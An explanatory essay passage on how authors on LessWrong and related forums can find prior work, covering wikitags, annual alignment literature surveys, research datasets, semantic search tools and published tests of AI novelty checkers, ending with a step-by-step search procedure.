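Likes determine the order of topics on the site's Concepts page, its main topic index. A commenter noticed that a tag with 136 posts was hard to find there because nobody had liked its page. Someone replied that much of the score so far came from two people who had gone through the pages, and that anyone who disagreed could add a like. An earlier project moved more than 500 pages from LessWrong's old wiki. *Latest and Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates* reports that even after the automated part, the cleanup took dozens of hours, and volunteers did much of it. Both projects saved useful text, but somebody still has to keep it up to date.

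### Following links between posts

An author who has found one relevant post can follow its links to older work and check LessWrong's list of later posts that mention it. On GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, the list also includes comments. The list for the Arbital announcement has three posts and a comment. Only one of the posts, which introduces Yudkowsky's articles, is mainly about the same material. The other two are about a new feed for the site and a month's assorted news.

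These lists work only if later authors link to earlier ones. Suppose people write ten posts about the same idea. Each author after the first links to one earlier post in the group with probability $p$, and otherwise to none. A reader who finds any one of the posts can reach all the others by following links in both directions only if all nine later authors added a link, which has probability

$$p^{9}.$$

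If 80% of authors add a link, this is only about 13%, and even at 90% it is only 39%. So link lists are least reliable where authors most often leave out prior work.

### Looking for one idea under two names

Suppose an author writing about superposition has never heard of the older research on "entangled" and "disentangled" representations that Stephen Casper pointed out. Tags, wikis and hand-written surveys could each lead the author to it, but only under certain conditions.

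| Tool | What the author finds first | When it leads to the older research |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong search, or Google restricted to the site | Posts that mention superposition | One of them also discusses entanglement |
| A wikitag for superposition | Posts that users have tagged | Someone has added the other name or a link to the page |
| The list of posts that mention a known post | Later posts that link to it | One of those posts makes the comparison |
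| Google Scholar | Papers that mention superposition | One of them cites the older papers |

Casper's post mentions both names, so a search for either could find it. But a search for "superposition" may also return many other posts, and the author has no reason to pick his. Searching for both names would narrow the results, but only someone who already suspected a connection would think to do that. A search tool that compares meanings might find the post without the second name. *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* describes one that a user made.

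If people might search for a topic under several names, the *Tagging FAQ* recommends that editors put all of them in the tag's description, so that the search bar finds the page under any of them. It also recommends naming a tag after the word most people would search for, such as "Emotions" instead of the more technical "Affect". This makes sense for most readers, but the academic term will often appear only in the description, and only if an editor knows it.

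In the discussion under *Site Meta More Tags Experimental*, a user suggested going further by having the site replace synonyms with a single official tag. That would work for two spellings of the same name, but it would be a mistake for superposition and entanglement, which overlap but aren't identical, because an author may need to explain the difference. It would be better to link the two pages and add a sentence about how they relate. Adding the link takes a few minutes, but someone like Casper first has to read both literatures and notice that they cover similar things.

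### Larks's reviews and the Alignment Newsletter

A survey can make many of these connections at once. If one person finds all ten posts in the earlier example and links to them in an eleventh, it no longer matters much that the later posts didn't link to the earlier ones. The commenter who recommended Google pointed out that anyone could write a post organising past discussions, but that almost nobody does.

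A forum author called Larks did something like this for the whole field every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks's *2021 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* takes 87 minutes to read and covers the research of more than 15 organisations, one at a time. It was partly a guide for donors, who could see what each institute had produced that year. But an author who wants to know whether anyone has made a particular argument would have to guess where that person worked, or read the whole review. The 2021 edition was the last, perhaps partly because of the work of covering a growing field every year.

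Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter was closer to what an author needs. From 2018 to 2022, Shah and a few other contributors summarised individual academic machine-learning papers and forum posts, usually adding an opinion, and put the summaries in a public spreadsheet. An author could search these summaries in fairly consistent language, which helps when the original titles use different terms. The newsletter covers only what its writers chose to read, and nothing published since it stopped.

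### The Shallow reviews

In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), Gavin Leech and a collaborator tried to summarise every live project in AI safety. They talked to a couple of dozen researchers to check their descriptions, and invited anyone they had missed to come forward. They failed to get retroactive funding, so the work was unpaid. The review ended with "See you in 5 years", but the next edition appeared a year later.

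This time they asked for money in advance. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech offered a basic update for $8,000, or 80 hours of work. For $13,000, they would check details much more thoroughly, and for $17,000 they would add a section on academic research and other work outside the community. Leech estimated that putting all the links in one place had been perhaps half of the first edition's value. Neel Nanda paid towards the basic version. He expected it to contain more errors than a better-funded one, but thought commenters would find most of them.

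Academic research was therefore optional, though it is the part of the literature that forum authors are most likely to miss. It is also harder to survey. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* says that some of AI safety has become mainstream, which makes it hard to find all the researchers who don't post on the forum. It gives the example of a paper from a language-processing conference that cites only the leading AI companies.

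The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers the year to 30 November 2025. It processed every alignment paper on arXiv, all Alignment Forum posts and a year's worth of Twitter, and kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. It groups these into research agendas, such as debate between AI systems or natural abstractions. Each of the roughly 80 entries took about two hours, or about 160 hours in total. The results are also available as a spreadsheet, which is easier to search than the post.

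Two hours is not much for some of these entries. The one on sparse coding, which splits a network's activations into simpler features, lists 44 outputs, so if it took the average time, each output got less than three minutes. An author interested in superposition should look there, but the one-sentence summary uses neither "superposition" nor "entanglement". It describes turning "polysemantic" activations into "monosemantic" features, so the author has to recognise another pair of terms.

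Someone writing about steering has to check several sections of the review, which lists 4 outputs under steering, 15 under activation engineering and 13 under character training and persona steering, possibly with some overlap. That is a manageable reading list, and a newcomer would probably take days to assemble it without the review. But the summaries describe what each group of researchers is trying to do and leave out the individual arguments, so an author with a specific objection to natural abstractions would get ten links and have to read them all. Someone might also have raised the objection in 2021, outside the period this edition covers.

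The 2025 edition also contained some invented titles. A commenter who was evidently involved in the work of AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, noticed that three of its outputs were listed with correct links but wrong titles. A critique listed in the same section did not seem to exist, and its web address looked like a placeholder written by a language model. A program that checked whether each link worked would have missed the three wrong titles unless it also compared them with the linked pages. Asked separately about AI assistance, the reviewers said they had written the review entirely themselves and pointed to a note on how they had used language models.

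The reviewers have considered replacing the annual edition with a continuously updated one. In an undated comment on Manifund, the crowdfunding site where the project had raised money, Leech promised to fund a further edition in full. He wrote that anyone could now generate a version with AI, but that experiments the year before had produced an "extremely lacklustre" set of categories. He thought AI was worth trying again, but predicted that the team would have to redo much of its output by hand.

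Authors could make the relevant wikitag page more useful for their own purposes by adding the works they find, with one sentence on how each relates to the topic. If fifty people write about the same topic in turn, and each uses the list to pick out the three closest earlier posts, they read 144 posts plus the list, instead of 1,225 with everyone reading every earlier post. Adding the sentences would take very little time, since an author who has just finished a search already knows what to write.

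## Can datasets and AI search tools find the prior work for an author?

A wikitag page or a survey lists only works that somebody has read and added. Software can compare a draft with every text in a collection, including posts that nobody tagged, and some tools also summarize what they find. Whether the search finds the closest earlier work depends on what the collection contains and how the software measures similarity.

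### The 2022 dataset

Kirchner and colleagues measured how fast alignment writing had grown by 2022 and also wanted to make it easier to search. They copied the forum posts, except for meetup announcements. For papers, they started with a 2020 bibliography compiled by others, then added works from two more bibliographies and the Alignment Newsletter. They transcribed recordings of talks and interviews with a voice-to-text service and hired contractors to clean up the transcripts, so the collection may include arguments that nobody had written down.

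Next, they calculated an embedding for each Alignment Forum post and arXiv paper. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts on similar subjects should have similar lists. They used a model called SPECTER, which produces 768 numbers from a paper's title and abstract. Forum posts don't always have an abstract, so they substituted the first two to five paragraphs. This probably works badly for a post that opens with an anecdote and gets to its argument in the sixth paragraph, because the embedding will mostly represent the anecdote.

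They found their five subject clusters with k-means clustering. The method places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its articles, and repeats the last two steps. They admitted that choosing five was partly subjective, and labelled the clusters agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. Different people dominated different clusters even though SPECTER's input did not include authors' names, which suggests that the clusters reflect real differences in what people work on. But the smallest cluster has 383 articles, so an author who knows which cluster a draft belongs to still has far too much to read.

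To find missing alignment papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers already in their collection from 1,679 other papers that those papers cite. They trained it on 80% of the papers, and on the rest its AUC (area under the curve, a standard score for classifiers) was 0.75. If you pick one alignment paper and one cited paper at random, there is a 75% chance that the classifier gives the alignment paper the higher score. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. AUC is not the share of the classifier's decisions that are right, which also depends on the score at which it starts accepting papers.

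The classifier is useful for keeping up with alignment research, but it could mislead someone checking for prior work. Kirchner and colleagues trained it to reject papers that alignment papers cite, including the older works from other fields that a forum author is most likely to miss. A search limited to papers it accepts could easily leave out the information bottleneck, which Wentworth needed in order to explain what his theory of abstractions added.

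### What became of the dataset

Volunteers at Stampy, the project behind the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, now maintain a version called the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*. Its page lists 14,271 entries, but someone has to update that figure by hand, so it may be out of date. The entries come from arXiv, the Alignment Forum, Arbital, blogs, YouTube and other sources. The 2022 collection had about 41,600 entries, including the material for comparison. One reason for the drop is that the volunteers include only selected posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum. They chose quality over quantity, which makes sense for answering newcomers' questions, but an author checking for prior work may need a post they left out.

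The public copy of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* is also outdated. The newest uploads were nine months old in a copy of its file list from about August 2024. In 2026, someone who described themselves as the main bottleneck to updating the dataset called the public copy out of date. A forum author who searches only this copy could miss several years of posts.

Three students at McGill University built the first chatbot on the 2022 data, which they describe in *Introducing AlignmentSearch* (Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee, 2023). They split the texts into blocks of about 220 tokens and calculated an embedding for each, at a total cost of about $50. When a user asks a question, the program finds the blocks with the most similar embeddings and gives them to ChatGPT, which writes an answer with links to the sources. Another mode shows only the search results, which is better for finding prior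 work because a fluent answer built from a few blocks doesn't show what ranked just below them.

Stampy's own chatbot works in much the same way. Because each passage comes with its source, the program can link to a real document, which makes fabricated references less likely. The model can still misdescribe the document, and the developers warn in *AI Safety Chatbot* that answers may be inaccurate despite the references. They also planned automatic updates to keep the chatbot's information current. A user later noticed that nobody had updated the dataset and asked under the announcement whether the chatbot was up to date.

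### How semantic search works

These chatbots find passages by semantic search, which compares embeddings instead of words. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|},$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. A draft about superposition in neural networks has the embedding (3, 4), an older paper about entangled representations has (4, 3), and a quantum physics paper that uses the word "superposition" on every page has (4, −3). The draft's similarity is 0.96 to the older paper and 0 to the physics paper. A keyword search for "superposition" would find the physics paper and miss the relevant older one. Willison, in *Semantic text search using embeddings*, gives the example of a search for "delicious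 beans" that can find a suitable text containing neither word.

Two posts that argue opposite sides of a question can have very similar embeddings because they share a subject, and an embedding search for one city may return texts about other cities. The author still has to read the results to find out whether any makes the same argument as their post.

An embedding model can also inherit the gaps between literatures. SPECTER was trained on citations to place a paper closer to the papers it cites than to those it doesn't. It doesn't need citations to embed a new text, so Kirchner and colleagues could use it on forum posts. But forum posts have few formal citations to learn from. If two groups of researchers have never cited each other, SPECTER's training did less to bring their papers close together, and this is where an author most needs help finding prior work. More recent tools mostly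 use general-purpose embedding models, which learn from many kinds of text and so depend less on who cites whom.

### Searching the forums by meaning

Two LessWrong users independently built semantic search tools for the site in 2026. *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* describes one that takes the address of a published post and returns the 100 most similar texts. It covers 36,220 LessWrong posts, about 290,000 comments, and articles from 173 Substack publications. The comments are valuable because people like Dan H and Steinhardt point out earlier work there. But the builder left out posts and comments with karma below 5, so the tool can't find an unpopular post that made the argument first.

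The tool also divides each long text into chunks, embeds the chunks, and averages them into a single embedding. This can hide a relevant passage. Suppose a post has ten chunks on ten unrelated subjects, and one of them matches a draft perfectly. If the chunks' embeddings are all at right angles and equally long, the similarity between the draft and the whole post is only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32.$$

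A post whose chunks all have a vague similarity of 0.5 to the draft would rank higher. The students' tool avoids this by searching the blocks separately, which is better for finding an argument that takes up two paragraphs of a long post.

The second tool lets authors paste in an unpublished draft. When its builder tried it on the text of its own announcement, *Semantic search over every LessWrong post*, the top result was the announcement of the first tool. This shows that the tool works, although the builder apparently found the predecessor only after finishing the project. The tool indexes new posts every few hours, and a million searches would cost 26 cents. The first builder thought the site should adopt semantic search as a core feature, and the cost of running searches is no obstacle to that.

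A search of LessWrong alone still can't find academic papers. Scry, a database that AI systems can query for a user, covers both forum posts and papers, according to its builder's announcement, *Show LW*. It combines embeddings with ordinary database queries, so someone writing about superposition should be able to ask for papers that resemble the draft but appeared before 2015. This would keep recent posts in the forum's vocabulary from filling the first page of results. The builder claimed in *Show EA* (2026) that Scry held 500 terabytes of text and 10 billion embeddings by September 2026. A larger collection is more likely to contain the closest prior work, but it also contains more texts that can outrank it.

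*Aaron Bergman's Shortform* introduced a semantic search tool for effective altruist and rationalist writing. The tool can rank EA Forum posts by a mix of karma and similarity, but karma doesn't help an author find out whether an idea is new. A more useful option has a small language model read the summaries of the results, which Bergman says judges relevance better.

Another LessWrong user started with about 350 AI safety papers, gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the ones it was confident were about safety. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers, each with a summary and tags. The user admits in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* that the method underrepresents blog posts and anything else without a preprint. When a commenter suggested adding Distill, an online journal that published some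 of the best-known interpretability research, the user found that the database had nothing from it. The database also covers only work from 2020 on, so it excludes Thorpe's 1989 paper on representation and the rest of the earlier literature, where a theoretical post's predecessors often appeared. Claude also scored each paper for novelty, but the user advised readers not to "put too much stock" in the scores.

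### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a search works:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant works found}}{\text{relevant works that exist}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant works found}}{\text{works returned}}.$$

Suppose 20 relevant works exist (the numbers are invented) and the top 50 search results contain 12 of them. Recall is 60% and precision is 24%. The author must check about four results for each relevant one, which is annoying but manageable. The bigger problem is that the search misses 40% of the relevant works. If the closest predecessor is no easier to find than the others, there is a 40% chance that the author never sees it.

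Looking further down the list usually raises recall and lowers precision. If the top 100 results contain 15 of the 20 relevant works, recall is 75% and precision is 15%. An author about to write "nobody has considered this before" needs high recall, while precision matters more to one who wants a few good introductions to a subject.

Authors can easily measure a search tool's precision by reading the results, but they can't measure its recall directly because they don't know how many relevant works exist. A search that misses most of them can still return a page of excellent results, so it's easy to overestimate a tool after using it for a week.

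An empty search is evidence that an idea is new, but often weaker evidence than it seems. Let $p$ be the probability, before searching, that a predecessor exists, and $m$ the probability that the search misses it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a predecessor exists is

$$\frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 50% and $m$ at 40%, this comes to about 29%. A second search with the same miss rate would lower it to 14% if the two searches were independent. But searches that use the same words in the same database are not independent, so the second may add almost nothing.

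### Recycled ideas that AI tools judged new

Language-model research tools automate more of the search. A typical one writes a query, reads the results, writes another query based on what it found, and then compares the most promising papers with the draft, much as a careful author would. Researchers who build automatic idea generators have used this kind of loop to discard ideas that already exist, so their tests show fairly well what it misses.

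In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 subject experts to look for copied ideas in 50 AI-written research documents. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches that of one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three papers without credit. After Gupta and Pruthi checked with the earlier papers' authors, 12 documents (24%) were confirmed as deserving a 4 or 5. Including cases where they couldn't reach those authors, the total was 18 (36%).

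Telling experts to assume plagiarism probably made them more likely to see it. In four cases, the earlier paper's authors lowered the score by at least two points, and the confirmed figure accounts for these corrections. But the experts had limited time, so they may have missed other sources. The sample is small, and many of the experts came from Gupta and Pruthi's professional networks.

One of the documents that scored 5 was a proposal for measuring how uncertain a language model is. It used the same method as an earlier paper but called that paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in a previous study had not noticed the resemblance, but they were rating how novel and feasible the proposals were and had no particular reason to look for a source. An author who has just received an exciting idea from a chatbot has similarly little reason to look for one.

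The documents that scored 5 had already passed an automated check. In the system that produced most of the proposals, a model searched Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, until it had made 10 rounds of queries or collected 100 papers. It then compared the proposal with the 10 most similar papers. The check removed only about 1% of proposals.

To find out where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as proposals that disguised their source. They then tested whether two models could detect the copying under different conditions.

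| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only the proposal | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognized the source when given it, so the main difficulty was finding it. If they recognized a source just as reliably after a search, GPT-4o's searches found the right paper about 77% of the time and Claude's about 58%. GPT-4o's score from memory may be misleadingly high because it had written the disguises. In a smaller test with 36 proposals, neither OpenScholar, a research tool that searches 45 million papers, nor the plagiarism detector Turnitin identified any of the sources.

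These tests used models from 2024, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. Because the tests also used only copied proposals, a program that labeled every idea unoriginal would have scored 100%.

### A better test with newer models

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured both kinds of error. They took 95 machine-learning papers published after March 2026, too late for the models to have seen them in training. They disguised each paper in four ways, ranging from a change of voice to a complete restructuring with a different theoretical starting point. Each check compared a disguised proposal with a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original. They also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that were new relative to an earlier pool, and parts of which researchers later published. A good check should reject the disguised papers and accept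 these ideas.

Among the seven existing checks they tested, those that rejected the most unoriginal work also tended to reject the most ideas that researchers went on to publish, so a strict check isn't necessarily good at identifying prior work. They also built their own check, ClaimNov, which splits a proposal into two or three claims on average and looks for the papers closest to each. A model rates how fully each paper covers the claim on a scale from 1 to 5, and a stronger model makes the final decision from all the ratings. ClaimNov caught 367 of the 380 proposals that disguised existing work, named the right source for 366 of them, and rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas. Without the claim-by-claim evidence, the final model rejected 11.8% of the later-published ideas.

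Splitting a draft into claims is a good idea for human authors too. Another test used 100 new ideas, each with one contribution from an earlier paper added. ClaimNov accepted 91, compared with 76 for the best existing check. Most forum posts are probably more like these mixtures than outright copies, and a report that matches one claim with one older paper gives an author most of what they need for a situating note.

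But Liu and colleagues put the original paper in the pool themselves, while an author has to find it among millions. ClaimNov's 97% success rate measures how well it compares papers, not how well it searches for them. If a search finds the right paper 77% of the time, as GPT-4o's apparently did, and the check then recognizes it 97% of the time, the two steps together will catch about 75% of predecessors.

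Other evaluations also mostly test how well a model judges novelty when it is given the literature. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas with experts' judgements of their novelty, and gives the model the related works for each idea. A survey, *Deep Research* (2025), describes a study with over 100 language-processing researchers in which AI judgements of novelty agreed less with expert reviewers than human judgements did. An author can't learn from either result how often a tool would find the right paper without help.

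Some scoring methods could even reward unfamiliar vocabulary. The novelty score in *LigBench* (2026) is

$$0.7\,s_{\text{sim}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{model}},$$

where $s_{\text{sim}}$ is higher when the idea is less similar to papers that a search has found, and $s_{\text{model}}$ is a language model's own estimate. Suppose the search misses the closest paper because it uses different terms, so $s_{\text{sim}}$ is 0.9. Even if the model suspects that the idea is old and gives it 0.2, the final score is 0.69. An author who invents new names for known concepts might therefore get a better score than one who uses the standard ones.

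None of these evaluations tests how well the tools find prior work for forum posts. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) instructs its AI reviewer not to use blogs or informal summaries as evidence of earlier academic work. This rule is reasonable for judging a machine-learning paper, but a reviewer that followed it would probably ignore most of LessWrong. It could then tell an alignment author that no close work exists, even if a well-known post had already made the same argument.

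Forum comments could provide a better test, because commenters on many old posts have named a predecessor that the author missed. Researchers could give a tool the original post without the comments, block pages that appeared later, and check whether it finds the predecessor. If it found 40 out of 50 predecessors, recall would be 80%, with a 95% interval from 67% to 89%. For a fair test, they would have to use posts whose comments were not in the model's training data, or test the search engine separately.

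### Does AI make a situating note nearly free?

A commenter on Hanson's essay recommended asking a chatbot whom a draft would cite. The commenter thought this would provide 90% of the value of a full literature review, and that authors therefore had no reason to skip it.

The question is worth asking, but the figure of 90% seems too optimistic. Gupta and Pruthi cite a 2024 study in which 78–90% of the papers that models cited without a search engine did not exist. In their own informal trials, they asked models to include citations in research proposals and mostly got a few famous papers. Newer models can search the web and should do much better, but an author still needs to check that the model searched and looked beyond the obvious works.

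Another commenter on the essay suggested having AI explain how a post relates to earlier work, but pointed out that this would not make writers read that work, which the commenter considered important. The campaigner for related-work sections made the same objection. The objection is strongest for beginners, who would learn the most from reading. An author who has not read the cited works also can't tell whether a generated note is accurate or answer a commenter who disputes it.

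AI mainly reduces the time it takes to find candidates. If the 8-hour search in the earlier example shrinks to 48 minutes, and the author then spends 40 minutes on each of the three closest works, the total is 2 hours and 48 minutes. That is less than the 5 hours the search saves the author on average, so AI removes much of the excuse for not looking.

Language models also make bad surveys easier to write. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It said this was partly because language models had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. Referees will presumably catch some of the worst surveys, but the rule also delays good ones. An alignment researcher can publish a survey immediately on a forum, but academics are less likely to find it there.

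The professor who commented on Hanson's essay was considering a more modest use for these tools, which was to send students an AI overview of their question before the first meeting so that they wouldn't spend it going over familiar ground. An overview used this way leads to reading and discussion, which usually doesn't happen when one is pasted at the end of a post that is already finished.

### A search an author could do in an afternoon

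1. Write down the two or three main claims of the post, one sentence each, without any terms invented on the forum. "Networks represent more features than they have dimensions" is a better query than "superposition", because an older paper may express the same idea in different words.

2. Paste the whole draft into a semantic search tool for LessWrong, then search for each claim separately. The separate searches can find a post that shares only one claim with the draft. Check when someone last updated the tool, and search by keyword for anything newer.

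3. Ask a language model with web access what other fields call the idea, and who worked on it before the forums existed. Tell it to include forum posts as well as papers. Use the names it suggests as search terms in Google Scholar even if its references look wrong, since a fabricated reference can still contain the right word.

4. Test each search on a work that it ought to find. If you already know a paper on entangled representations and the search doesn't return it, change the query before believing that nothing else exists.

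5. Compare two searches that work differently. If one finds $a$ relevant works, the other finds $b$, and $k$ appear in both, a rough estimate of the total is

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{k}.$$

Suppose Google Scholar finds 12 relevant works, a semantic search finds 10, and 6 works appear in both. The estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 / 6), and you have found 16, so about 4 may still be missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent. If both tend to miss the same works, more than 4 are missing.

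6. Open the three closest works and read the parts that bear on your claims. Check the title and authors against the original, and find the passage that supports each thing the note says about it. If the language model wrote that a theorem assumes complete preferences, you should be able to point to the assumption.

7. Write the situating note yourself, and say where you searched, when, and with which terms. A chatbot's assurance that the idea is new does not belong in the note, because readers have no way to check what it looked at.
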